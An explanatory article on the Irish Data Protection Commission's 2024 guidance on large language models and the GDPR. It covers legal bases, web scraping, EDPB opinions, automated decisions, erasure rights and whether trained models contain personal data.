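# The Irish Data Protection Commission's July 2024 guidance on AI, large language models and data protection

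## What the guidance is and the law it applies

*AI, Large Language Models and Data Protection* (2024) is a short guidance text on how European data protection law applies to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Ireland's data protection regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), published it on its website on 18 July 2024. The law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018 and governs what organisations may do with information about people.

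The Irish law firm William Fry, in *European Regulators Chime in on the Interplay between Data Protection and AI*, described the text as the DPC's first official guidance on data protection and AI. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, noted that it followed guidance from the French and Hamburg regulators. The DPC's text is about 2,000 words long and is written for people who use chatbots as well as for organisations that buy or build AI products.

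### Why an Irish text matters across Europe

Every country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) has its own authority to enforce the GDPR. A company with users in all of them would otherwise have to deal with some thirty regulators, so Article 56 puts one, the lead supervisory authority, in charge of the company's cross-border processing. This is the regulator of the country where the company has its main EU establishment.

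The DPC's page for businesses, *One Stop Shop (OSS)*, explains how to find that establishment. Normally it is the company's central administration in the EU. If a different EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to put those decisions into effect, that office counts instead. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, although the GDPR still applies to it if it offers services to people there.

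Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and OpenAI, according to Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*. The DPC calls this a "unique regulatory vantage point" in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), its review of five years of supervising AI products.

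Even when the DPC is the lead authority, another authority can take a case that concerns only its own country, and any authority concerned can act alone in urgent cases. Ordinarily, the DPC sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the DPC does not accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree common positions. The guidance therefore has no special force in France or Germany. It matters there because the DPC writes the first draft of any decision on how, say, Meta trained a model, and the guidance was the DPC's earliest general account of how it interprets the law on that subject.

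### Where personal data enters a language model

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a report for the EDPB (Barbera, 2025), describes large language models as deep learning models that process and generate human-like language. In training, a developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, which repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The finished model consists of these numbers and holds no searchable copy of the text, but it can retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them, which is known as memorisation.

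Fine-tuning is a second, smaller round of training for a finished model, using specialised material such as contracts or support tickets. A person uses the model by typing a prompt, and the model generates an answer.

Personal data can enter at each of these stages, and the DPC mentions them all. The original training text may include it, since developers often draw on publicly accessible web pages, and so may the fine-tuning material. Staff or customers may type it into prompts. It may also appear in the answers, either because the model reproduces a memorised passage or because it generates a statement, true or false, about a real person. A provider that stores prompts may then train its next model on them. The Council of Europe's *Expert Report on Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models* also identifies risks across the whole life cycle, from training to the integration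 of a model into other software.

In July 2024 the DPC left open the harder question of whether the trained model, as a file of numbers, itself contains personal data. Two months later it asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) when a model counts as anonymous, and the Board replied that December (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

### The GDPR's vocabulary

Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable living person, who is called the data subject. Examples include a name, an email address, a location record or a set of details that together single someone out. Processing means practically anything an organisation does with personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting, sharing and deleting it.

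The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, so who has them depends on which organisation in a chain of suppliers decided why and how to process the data.

A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Article 6 offers six:

- the data subject's consent
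- necessity for a contract with the data subject
- a legal obligation
- the protection of someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- legitimate interests, which require a legitimate aim, processing that is necessary for it, and a balance that does not tip in favour of the data subject's own interests and rights

Processing special category data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, requires both a legal basis and one of the exceptions listed in Article 9, which otherwise prohibits it.

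The controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In the DPIA, the controller describes the planned processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures against them. If the controller finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the regulator before the processing starts.

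Some of this law may change. On 21 October 2026 the EU's governments agreed a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. They want to keep the present definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They also want to add an express provision to the GDPR that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for developing and operating AI. The amendments are not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

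### One firm in both roles

The DPC divides its advice between organisations that use AI products (deployers) and those that design, train or supply them (providers). The advice for providers applies to anyone who creates an AI product that uses personal data, or who adapts an existing product to a new purpose, whether or not they sell it. One firm can therefore be both. For example, an insurance broker might license a language model, fine-tune it on customer emails and give it to staff for drafting replies. The broker would be a deployer because it uses the product in its own work, and a provider because it fine-tuned the model for that work.

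The broker is also a controller, since it chose the emails and the purpose. A cloud company that runs the fine-tuning on the broker's instructions, and does nothing else with the emails, is a processor. If the cloud company kept the emails to improve its own models, it would become a controller for that use, because the purpose would be its own.

The guidance invokes four of the principles in Article 5 GDPR by name, and the broker runs into each of them:

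- **Lawfulness, fairness and transparency.** The broker needs a legal basis for the fine-tuning, and its customers need to know about it.
- **Purpose limitation.** An organisation that collected data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Customers wrote to report a burst pipe or renew a policy. Unless it has their consent or a specific law to rely on, the broker has to weigh how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, how sensitive the emails are, what the reuse could do to the customers and what safeguards it has.
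- **Storage limitation.** The broker may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. Deleting old emails from the mail server achieves little if a copy survives in the fine-tuning set.
- **Accountability.** The broker must be able to demonstrate all of this to a regulator, which in practice means written records.

The emails will also contain information the broker did not intend to collect. A claim may describe an illness, which is special category data, or name the other driver in a collision, who has never dealt with the broker.

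In December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) declared in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that training AI models on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. The companies concerned had planned to use messages that their AI tools could reach through users' private accounts, whereas the broker is itself a party to the emails it holds. It is unclear how far the DPC would extend its reasoning to ordinary business correspondence. But it was also concerned about people who write to an account holder without knowing that an AI agent can read the messages, and the other driver is in a similar position.

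### The five opening risks

The guidance begins with a short explanation of the technology and then a list of five risks, which the DPC addresses to individuals and organisations together. Eight points for organisations using AI follow, and then twelve for designers, developers and providers. The five opening risks are these:

- Developers may train models on large amounts of personal data, sometimes unnecessarily and without people's knowledge or agreement.
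- Personal data that goes into a system or comes out of it may be inaccurate, or the organisation may keep it too long. The DPC's example is an organisation that uses AI outputs in making decisions.
- Whoever holds a model based on someone's personal data may share it with others, who use it for purposes that person does not know of or agree with, or who fail to secure the data.
- Inaccurate or incomplete training data may bias a system and so lead to decisions that affect people's rights.
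- Fine-tuning a model on new personal data may expose people to all of these risks when they were not exposed before.

The second and fourth risks affect different people, although they look similar. A wrong fact harms the person it is about, while a skewed training set can harm someone whose data was never in it, such as an applicant from a group the data under-represents. The Cork broker creates the fifth risk by training the licensed model on emails from its customers, who may have had no connection with the model before then.

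The DPC addresses much of this list to the individual reader as "you", but the practical advice that follows is all for organisations.

### Legal status

The guidance creates no new duties. Article 57 GDPR requires every regulator to make the public aware of risks and rights, and to make controllers and processors aware of their obligations. The guidance is part of that task. Regulators' binding powers come from Article 58, which lets them ban processing, impose fines or order a company to comply. To use those powers against a company, the DPC has to show that the company breached the GDPR itself, not just that it departed from the guidance.

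The text is in the blog section of the DPC's website. Lewis Silkin called it a blog post, while William Fry called it official guidance. The DPC does not seem to distinguish between the two. Three of the six items under "New Guidance" in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) link to pages in the blog section.

The guidance is worded cautiously throughout. An organisation that uses an AI product "could be a data controller", and if so, the DPC suggests that it consider a formal risk assessment. A provider's plans "may require" a DPIA. The word "must" appears only five times, four of them in the part for providers. Some of this caution is reasonable, because whether a firm is a controller depends on facts the DPC cannot know in advance. But the law can be stricter than this wording suggests. Article 35 makes a DPIA compulsory where processing is likely to be high-risk, and the DPC mentions only in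 a footnote that such assessments are sometimes mandatory.

William Fry's summary overstated the guidance by saying that it requires an impact assessment for any use of special category data or new technology. The DPC says only that new technology is one reason an assessment may be needed, and it does not mention special category data. The GDPR does require an assessment for large-scale processing of special category data, so the firm's summary has some basis in law.

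### What the DPC left unnamed

That is one of four notable absences. The others are scraping, legitimate interests and the right to object.

The guidance addresses scraping, the automated collection of information from public web pages, without using the word. The DPC reminds providers that the GDPR covers publicly accessible personal data, and it advises organisations to protect personal data on their own websites from collection for AI training. The guidance does not detail how to scrape lawfully. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) later supplied that detail.

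The omission of legitimate interests is more serious. The DPC mentions the need for a legal basis twice but names none of the GDPR's six. Private companies that scrape the web for training data often rely on legitimate interests, as the EDPB observed. Developers who read the guidance in 2024 would have learned that they needed a legal basis, but not which one might be valid or how to test it.

The guidance does not address special category data. It suggests that a DPIA may be necessary where a provider uses data about minors or vulnerable people, but that is a different category. It does not tell a hospital, for example, that Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies.

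The DPC tells providers to explain to people how they can exercise their rights, which "include the rights of access, rectification or erasure". The list is not exhaustive, but it omits the right to object, which one would expect to see there. Article 21 GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests or a public task, so for much AI training it is the most direct way to ask a company to stop using their data. The DPC has since given this right far more prominence. Its September 2026 review has a separate section on it, and in its December 2026 statement the DPC reminded individuals that they can opt out of AI model training.

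## Using personal data to train a model

The DPC says that the GDPR covers personal data even when anyone can read it on the web. It says providers must consider why people made such data public when assessing whether collecting it is necessary and proportionate, including what people could reasonably expect to happen to the data "beyond, for instance, others viewing or reading it".

The wording is awkward, but it seems to mean that someone who publishes something for others to read does not necessarily expect it to be used in other ways. For example, a man who puts his phone number on a community website because his dog is missing wants strangers to ring him about the dog. A councillor who publishes a speech presumably expects people to quote it, criticise it and perhaps run it through software. The DPC's approach would treat the two texts differently, even though they are equally public.

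The guidance does not tell providers what to do if training goes beyond what people expected. Under the GDPR, such training is not automatically unlawful, because expectations are one factor in a wider balancing test, which the DPC did not set out.

### Scraped, held and shared data

This reasoning matters most for scraped data, but a company that wants to train a model on data it already holds also has to consider whether its existing legal basis covers the new purpose. Often it won't, because a legal basis covers a particular purpose. An online shop's contract with a customer covers using their address to deliver a parcel, but not to train a language model, because delivery doesn't require one. The shop would need another basis for training, and it would also have to check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, as the insurance broker did. The DPC does not separate these two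 questions. Unlike a scraper, the shop can email its customers, explain the plan and let them refuse.

A company may also obtain data from another organisation under a sharing agreement. The DPC says the company must still have a legal basis for training on the data, and that the processing must be fair and transparent. This warning is useful because a company could mistake a signed agreement for permission. If a recruitment site licenses its CVs to an AI developer, the licence sets out the two companies' obligations to each other, but it is not a contract with the applicants, who uploaded their CVs to find work.

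The same applies when the shared data was scraped. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping, the scraper and a developer who later reuses the dataset are each responsible for their own processing. If the developer commissions the scraping and tells the scraper what to collect, the scraper is normally only a processor, and the developer is responsible for the collection too.

### Advice for website owners

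The DPC advises organisations to protect personal data on their own websites unless they have already agreed with the staff or users concerned that it can be used for AI training, or those people would reasonably expect that use. The DPC does not say how to protect the data. The usual tools are a login, a CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop software) and robots.txt, a file used to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site, though crawlers can ignore it.

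Even so, the platform owner's choice affects its users' legal position. In the EDPB's examples, people can reasonably expect developers to collect their data from a freely accessible platform that does not prohibit scraping and warns users it may happen, but not from one that uses robots.txt and CAPTCHA and expressly forbids AI training. An owner that only adds a warning may therefore weaken its users' case against a scraper. However, the EDPB says the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements*, thought the draft gave platform operators important guidance but did not answer every question.

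### The legitimate interests test

On 4 September 2024, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models. Article 64(2) GDPR lets any national authority request an opinion on a matter of general application, and the DPC pointed out that the authorities had no harmonised position. The EDPB adopted its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) in response on 17 December.

Besides asking about anonymous models, the DPC had asked how a company can justify relying on legitimate interests when it develops or operates a model, and what follows if the training was unlawful. The answer on legitimate interests sets out a three-step test that the guidance lacks. A developer has to pass all three steps and document the assessment.

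The developer first identifies an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB accepts that building a chatbot to assist users, detecting fraud and improving the detection of security threats can all qualify. Most developers should be able to meet this requirement. If a general-purpose model's eventual uses are undecided, the draft scraping guidelines recommend stating at least whether the aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or external use.

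Next, the developer has to show that the processing is necessary. It must serve the stated purpose, and there must be no less intrusive method reasonably available that would work just as well. If a model built without personal data would achieve that purpose, using personal data is not necessary. The amount of data also matters, because a developer that needs some personal data may not need all it can find.

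The DPC's advice to consider non-AI alternatives also applies to training a model on personal data. A council that wants to direct residents to the right form might be able to use a menu of questions instead of fine-tuning a model on residents' letters. But an alternative counts only if it achieves the same purpose, so whether one exists depends on how the developer describes that purpose. There are several non-AI ways of "telling residents when to put their bins out", but none if the purpose is described as "building a chatbot". The DPC asks providers to consider their goals as well as their purpose, which should encourage them to describe what they want to achieve rather than the tool they want to build.

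The final step is to balance the developer's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The EDPB looks at how private the data is, how much of it the developer uses, whether it concerns children, and what could happen to people as a result. Reasonable expectations come in at this point. The relevant facts include:

- whether the data was public, and whether the person made it public
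- where it came from and what privacy settings the site offered
- whether the person has any relationship with the developer
- what else people might use the model for
- whether the person even knows the data is online

The EDPB says that mentioning AI training in a developer's privacy policy does not necessarily mean people can reasonably expect it.

If the balance goes against the developer, extra safeguards may change the result, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The developer could replace real names and email addresses with fake ones, or wait between collecting the data and training on it so that people have time to object. It could also offer an unconditional opt-out. This goes further than Article 21 of the GDPR, under which people object on grounds relating to their own situation and the developer can refuse if it has compelling reasons.

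The opinion doesn't weight these factors and leaves nearly every conclusion to case-by-case assessment. Developers can therefore use it to work out what to document, but they often can't use it to predict whether a regulator will agree with them.

### Draft rules for scraping

The EDPB gave more specific guidance on 7 July 2026, when it adopted its draft Guidelines 03/2026. It took comments until 30 October and appears not to have issued a final version by early December. The draft covers private organisations that train generative AI on data from outside sources, so it does not help the online shop with its own customer records.

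According to *Caught in the web*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the EDPB's draft confirms that legitimate interests is the most likely legal basis and effectively rules out consent. The EDPB reasons that a scraper has no direct relationship with the people whose data it collects and usually cannot identify them all to ask for consent.

The draft distinguishes targeted from untargeted scraping by the instructions a developer gives, whatever software it uses. A targeted scraper might collect only pages in one language or on one topic. An untargeted crawler follows every link it finds, so a short list of addresses can grow to cover a large part of the internet. The developer then knows much less about what it has collected. The EDPB does not prohibit untargeted scraping, but says narrower criteria may be crucial to passing the necessity step.

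Before collecting anything, developers should consider using synthetic (artificially generated) data. They should also set precise criteria and filter out unnecessary categories such as bank transactions or location data. Under the draft, they should leave out sites used mainly by minors and sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt. During and after collection, they should use pattern-matching to remove items such as phone numbers, and anonymise or pseudonymise the rest where feasible.

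The draft's advice on robots.txt is stricter than the 2024 opinion's. The opinion listed avoiding sites that use robots.txt to refuse scraping among the extra safeguards that might help a developer in the balancing test. The draft treats it as part of data minimisation, the GDPR's rule against collecting more personal data than the purpose requires. If the final text keeps this approach, respecting robots.txt will probably add little to a developer's case in the balancing test, since the law would require it anyway.

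Two of the draft's examples show where the line might fall. A company that gathers online voice recordings for a voice-generation tool, and does nothing to protect the recordings or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests. A company building a text model may generally pass the balancing step if it:

- uses only freely accessible material that people have clearly made public themselves
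- leaves out copyright-protected content unless its use for data mining is permitted
- limits memorisation and problematic outputs
- helps people exercise their rights
- names its sources in a public privacy policy

#### Telling people

Article 14 GDPR normally requires an organisation that obtains personal data from a source other than the people concerned to inform them. An exception applies where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says commercial developers should not routinely rely on this exception. They have to weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not being told, considering how many people are in the dataset, how old the data is and what safeguards apply.

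In one example, a developer collects a huge set of social media and discussion forum posts going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, and does not have to contact everyone. In another, a developer collects data from the last two years on a closed group of 5,000 people, including their full names and email addresses, and should inform each of them. A developer that is exempt from contacting people individually must still publish a notice explaining, as completely as it can, what it collected, why, on what legal basis and from which sources.

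#### Sensitive data collected by accident

A broad crawl will almost certainly pick up special category data, and filters will miss some of it. The prohibition in Article 9 could make most large-scale scraping unlawful if it is read strictly.

The EDPB gets around this by relying on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. The Court found that Article 9's prohibition applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine has to assess sensitive material when someone asks it to check the results for their name.

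The EDPB considers that this reasoning can be relevant to AI training, under four conditions. The processing must have relevant similarities to a search engine's. Any special category data must be incidental and residual, meaning the developer did not want it and some got through despite measures to keep it out. It must be difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether the data is there. And the developer must take measures to prevent its spread, including filtering before collection, deleting any special category data it finds, testing whether people can extract such data from the model, and monitoring the model's outputs after release.

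The first of these conditions is the weakest part of the argument. The draft does not explain how training a model is similar to running a search engine. A search engine can remove a link after a complaint, but the EDPB itself acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

### A forum about illness

Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot on a forum where people with chronic illnesses compare symptoms and treatments. Anyone can read the posts, and the site has no robots.txt file. Members use nicknames, but many mention their age, town and hospital, which together could identify them.

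A developer who wants to train a commercial chatbot on posts from a patient forum will quickly find a warning in the DPC's guidance. Members posted to get advice from other patients, which is a very different purpose. But the guidance doesn't give the developer a way to decide whether to use the posts.

Under the 2024 opinion, the developer has a legitimate interest in building the chatbot, but it would find it harder to show that it needs the forum posts. If it only wants the model to write fluent English, it can get suitable text elsewhere. It has a stronger case if the model is meant to understand how patients describe pain, although it would have to explain why it could not remove the names of towns and hospitals first. When the developer's interest is weighed against those of the forum's members, the fact that anyone can read the posts counts in its favour, but the sensitivity of the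 posts and the members' reasons for writing them count heavily against it. A developer with a specific medical purpose and strong safeguards might narrowly pass.

The developer would still have to comply with Article 9, and the draft guidelines don't help much with that. Health data on a forum about illness is not incidental, and the developer can easily tell in advance that it is there. The reasoning from *GC and Others* therefore does not apply, and the developer needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 itself. Getting explicit consent from every member is hardly practical. The nearest alternative is the exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. That might cover a member's post knowingly describing her own diabetes on an open page, but not her account of her mother's dementia, because her mother did not publish it. A forum like this will contain many posts of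 both kinds, and the developer would have to separate them. As things stand, it should probably not use the forum.

The result is less clear if the forum is one of several million sites in a broad crawl. *GC and Others* might then help the developer justify using a stray remark about illness from a cooking blog. It is less likely to help with the forum, which the developer should have excluded in advance. The same sentence about an illness could therefore be lawful training data if it came from the blog but unlawful if it came from the forum.

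The duty to inform people also depends on how easily the developer can contact them. If the forum has 5,000 active members and a way to message them, the developer would probably have to contact each one. For an archive of old posts written under untraceable nicknames, a public notice could be enough.

### Too lenient or too strict?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, told the EDPB in October 2026 that the draft does not go far enough. It wants the Board to state more firmly when scraping for AI training is unlawful, which EPIC thinks is nearly always. It also objects that the draft leaves out data brokers, who scrape material and sell it for many purposes. This second objection seems right, because most of the draft's safeguards have to be in place before collection, and a buyer cannot narrow the criteria for a crawl that someone else has already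 run. The GDPR does still apply to brokers, and a developer who buys from one is responsible for its own use of the data.

The opposite complaint is that developers cannot fully comply. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but objects that the EDPB does not always adjust its requirements to match. The draft partly supports this objection. The EDPB writes that it is "not obvious" how a developer can demonstrate compliance for datasets whose contents it cannot fully determine, then says the developer must do so anyway.

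Governments have made a broader version of this argument. White reported that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who presented the EU governments' position on data law in October 2026, said simpler rules would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation. The present rules do not amount to a ban, because the EDPB's text-model example offers developers a workable route. But they make indiscriminate scraping risky, which is a real constraint for a developer that believes it needs most of the web.

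### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed legislation to settle part of this argument. The Digital Omnibus provision on AI and legitimate interests was Article 88c in the Commission's proposal and is Article 88bis in the governments' version. According to KIberblick, it would write into law a practice whose legality has been disputed.

*AI* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, argues that the change would be much larger, with the law assuming that AI companies' interests outweigh people's rights, including those of people who have never been their customers. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, called this "digital expropriation". The governments added references to the right to object and to controllers' general duties, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway.

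The disagreement is about whether the balancing step would still apply. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Article 6 would remain the legal basis, with a right to object. The wording of Article 6(1)(f) includes the balancing step, so a provision that only refers to it should leave all three steps in place. If courts instead read the new article as settling the balance in advance, noyb's description would be much more accurate.

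The governments also want to allow the use of sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards, according to White. This amendment could matter more for the illness forum, because Article 9 is the developer's main obstacle there and a clearer right to rely on legitimate interests would not remove it.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, Rudl reported, although the German objections he described mostly concerned cookies. The European Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In December 2026, the Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations with the governments could proceed. Until the two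 sides agree a text and it takes effect, developers who rely on legitimate interests have to pass all three steps.

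## Checks before using an AI product, and people's rights over their data

Most organisations will never train a language model from scratch. They buy an AI product, and the Data Protection Commission wants them to find out several things before they start using it:

- what personal data the product uses, and how
- where the data goes if a third party handles any of it
- whether the supplier keeps the data or reuses it
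- how the product lets the organisation meet its own GDPR duties

The DPC expects suppliers to answer these questions clearly in their documentation, but does not tell deployers what to do if the answers are vague. Deployers must be able to demonstrate compliance, so they should probably get the answers in writing or choose another product.

For example, a building-supplies wholesaler in Limerick that wants an assistant to answer staff questions from company documents would need to know whether it will read personnel files as well as price lists. If the supplier has servers or support staff outside the European Economic Area, the GDPR's rules on international transfers apply. If the supplier trains its own models on the wholesaler's prompts, the supplier needs its own legal basis. The last question on the list is the easiest to neglect, because a missing search or delete function causes no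 trouble until somebody asks for their data.

### The listed risks and the rules behind them

The DPC warns about staff typing personal data into other companies' tools. If a wholesaler's salesperson pastes a customer's complaint into a free chatbot, the wholesaler has sent the customer's data to a company it may have no agreement with. Article 28 GDPR requires a contract binding any processor to follow the controller's instructions, and consumer accounts seldom come with such a contract. Article 32 also requires security appropriate to the risk.

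If the assistant has memorised a stranger's phone number from its training data and reproduces it in an answer, the number may end up in the wholesaler's chat logs. The wholesaler is then processing personal data, so it needs a legal basis and should not keep data it has no use for. It can't prevent memorisation in a model that someone else trained, but it can control what it does with the answers.

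Suppliers often add filters that block certain prompts or answers. The DPC notes that people can attack and circumvent these filters, which it treats as a security risk. It tells deployers to find out how far they and their supplier are each obliged to address this risk, so the contract should make clear who tests and who repairs the filters.

The accuracy principle in Article 5 applies to inaccurate output. If a manager uses the assistant to draft a personnel note that wrongly records two disciplinary warnings instead of one, the wholesaler holds a false record about an employee. The fairness principle also applies if output is biased. Inaccuracy and bias are more serious when a decision depends on the output.

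The DPC also warns that an organisation without a retention schedule risks breaching the storage limitation principle. Many companies have a schedule for personnel files, but fewer will have thought about chat histories or the copies of files that the assistant's search software makes.

### When software makes the decision

The DPC cautions against relying on AI output "without critical human analysis or intervention". It does not mention Article 22 GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention,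 express their point of view and contest the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how much software can contribute to a decision before Article 22 applies. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weighting secret. It argued that its clients made the decisions.

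The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank generally did not have the information to do so. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it individually.

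The ruling's reasoning suggests that a person's formal power to decide matters little if the score determines the outcome nearly every time, though the ruling does not set out a test for human review. Suppose 400 people apply to manage the wholesaler's warehouse and software scores them all. If a personnel officer approves the rejections in one batch without opening an application, the software has made the decisions. If she carefully reads the 20 highest-scoring applications, only those 20 applicants have had a real review. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers.

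Her legal position would be much safer if she read every application, had the authority to depart from the score and sometimes did. The case is less clear if she reads only summaries written by a language model. She is using her judgement, but she can't notice a qualification that the summary left out. If the summary also recommends rejection and she never opens the application, the summary probably plays the "determining role" that concerned the CJEU.

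A reviewer who agrees with the software 98% of the time might be approving its output without checking it, or the software might usually be right. The wholesaler should therefore record what reviewers looked at as well as how often they disagreed with the software.

The European Commission proposed relaxing this rule in the Digital Omnibus. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described the proposal as a move away from the general ban. By March 2026 the governments' draft appeared to have dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

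### "Can you do it?"

The DPC asks whether an organisation could comply if someone requested access to their personal data in an AI system, or its deletion. A controller normally has one month to respond, or up to three if requests are complex or numerous. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and an explanation of how it is used, and Article 16 to the correction of mistakes. Article 17 gives a narrower right to erasure, which applies, for example, when the controller no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully, but not when the law requires the controller to keep it.

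Suppose a sales manager left the wholesaler two years ago and now asks it to erase her data. The wholesaler may have to keep her payroll records for tax purposes, but that doesn't justify keeping copies in the assistant, where her data is in four places.

Colleagues have typed her name into prompts, and their chat histories still contain it. The wholesaler's administrator can search for these conversations and delete them, but a search for her name will miss a prompt that only mentions "the woman who used to run the Ennis account". If staff used private accounts with another chatbot, the administrator cannot search or delete those conversations.

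The supplier may keep its own copies of prompts and answers in its logs. The wholesaler can instruct the supplier to delete any copies it holds as a processor. If the supplier keeps some for its own purposes, it has to assess the erasure request itself. Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires the wholesaler to tell recipients of the data about the erasure.

The assistant finds relevant passages in an index of company documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The index holds copies, so deleting a document from the shared drive may leave its text in the assistant. If only the index entry is deleted, the software may restore it from the document at the next update. Whoever runs the index has to remove the document, the index entry and any cached answers.

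**The fine-tuned model.** The wholesaler fine-tuned a licensed model on old sales emails, including hers. It can delete her emails from the training set, but that does not change the model. The wholesaler could block answers about her, try to make the model unlearn her emails, or go back to the licensed version and repeat the fine-tuning without them. If the supplier hosts the model, the supplier has to do this work on the wholesaler's instructions. Anything about her in the original licensed model is a matter for the company that trained it.

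*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of removal methods, warns against confusing these operations. Blocking an answer may leave the information recoverable, and proof that information has been removed from a model does not show that it has been removed from the whole system.

Another reason access is difficult at the model layer is that an administrator can search logs for the sales manager's name but not billions of parameters, and asking the model about her may only produce invented answers. The wholesaler could probably help her most by confirming that her emails were in the training set and giving her copies of any it still has. Correction is similarly limited. If the assistant wrongly tells staff that she was dismissed because of an error in a document, the wholesaler can correct the document, but if the error comes from the model, a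 filter or a corrected document changes the answer without correcting the model.

### Does the model contain personal data?

Regulators disagree about whether people have any rights over the model itself. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI, argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models store no personal data. On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model.

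Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are usually shorter than words. The name Mia Müller, for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores numbers that represent how tokens relate to one another, such as how likely "ller" is to follow "Mü" in a given context. The HmbBfDI considers that these relationships reflect patterns in language, and that a fragment like "ller" does not point to a particular person, unlike the IP addresses and exam answers that the CJEU has treated as personal data.

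The HmbBfDI then responds to the objection that people have extracted training data from models. It says that a plausible answer may match the training data by coincidence, and that checking requires access to that data. It also argues that extraction takes expertise and money and may be illegal in Germany. This matters because the CJEU disregards ways of identifying someone that are unlawful or take disproportionate effort.

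The token argument seems to prove too much, because it would also mean that an ordinary text file holds no personal data. A text file, too, stores a name as a series of numbers, none of which identifies anyone alone. The relevant test is whether someone can recover the name and the facts attached to it. The HmbBfDI replies that, unlike an encrypted file, a model has no key that can restore its complete training data. That is true, but the sales manager is concerned only with the passages about her. The HmbBfDI's point about effort is stronger, because the effort required can differ from one model to another.

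The EDPB took this case-by-case approach in its December 2024 opinion. It said a model's parameters can "absorb" personal data, and that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Models trained on personal data are therefore not always anonymous, and a model built to imitate a particular person's voice is never anonymous.

Any other model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the personal data of any person in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through prompts, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and time involved, other information available to them, and developments in technology. A public model may need to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees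 can use.

The controller has to supply the evidence. The EDPB suggests that regulators look at:

- how the developer chose its sources and filtered out personal data
- whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to reduce the influence of any one record
- what measures reduce the risk of personal data in the answers
- how the developer tested the model against known attacks, and what it found

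Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If the documentation does not show that the anonymisation worked, the regulator may find a breach of the accountability principle.

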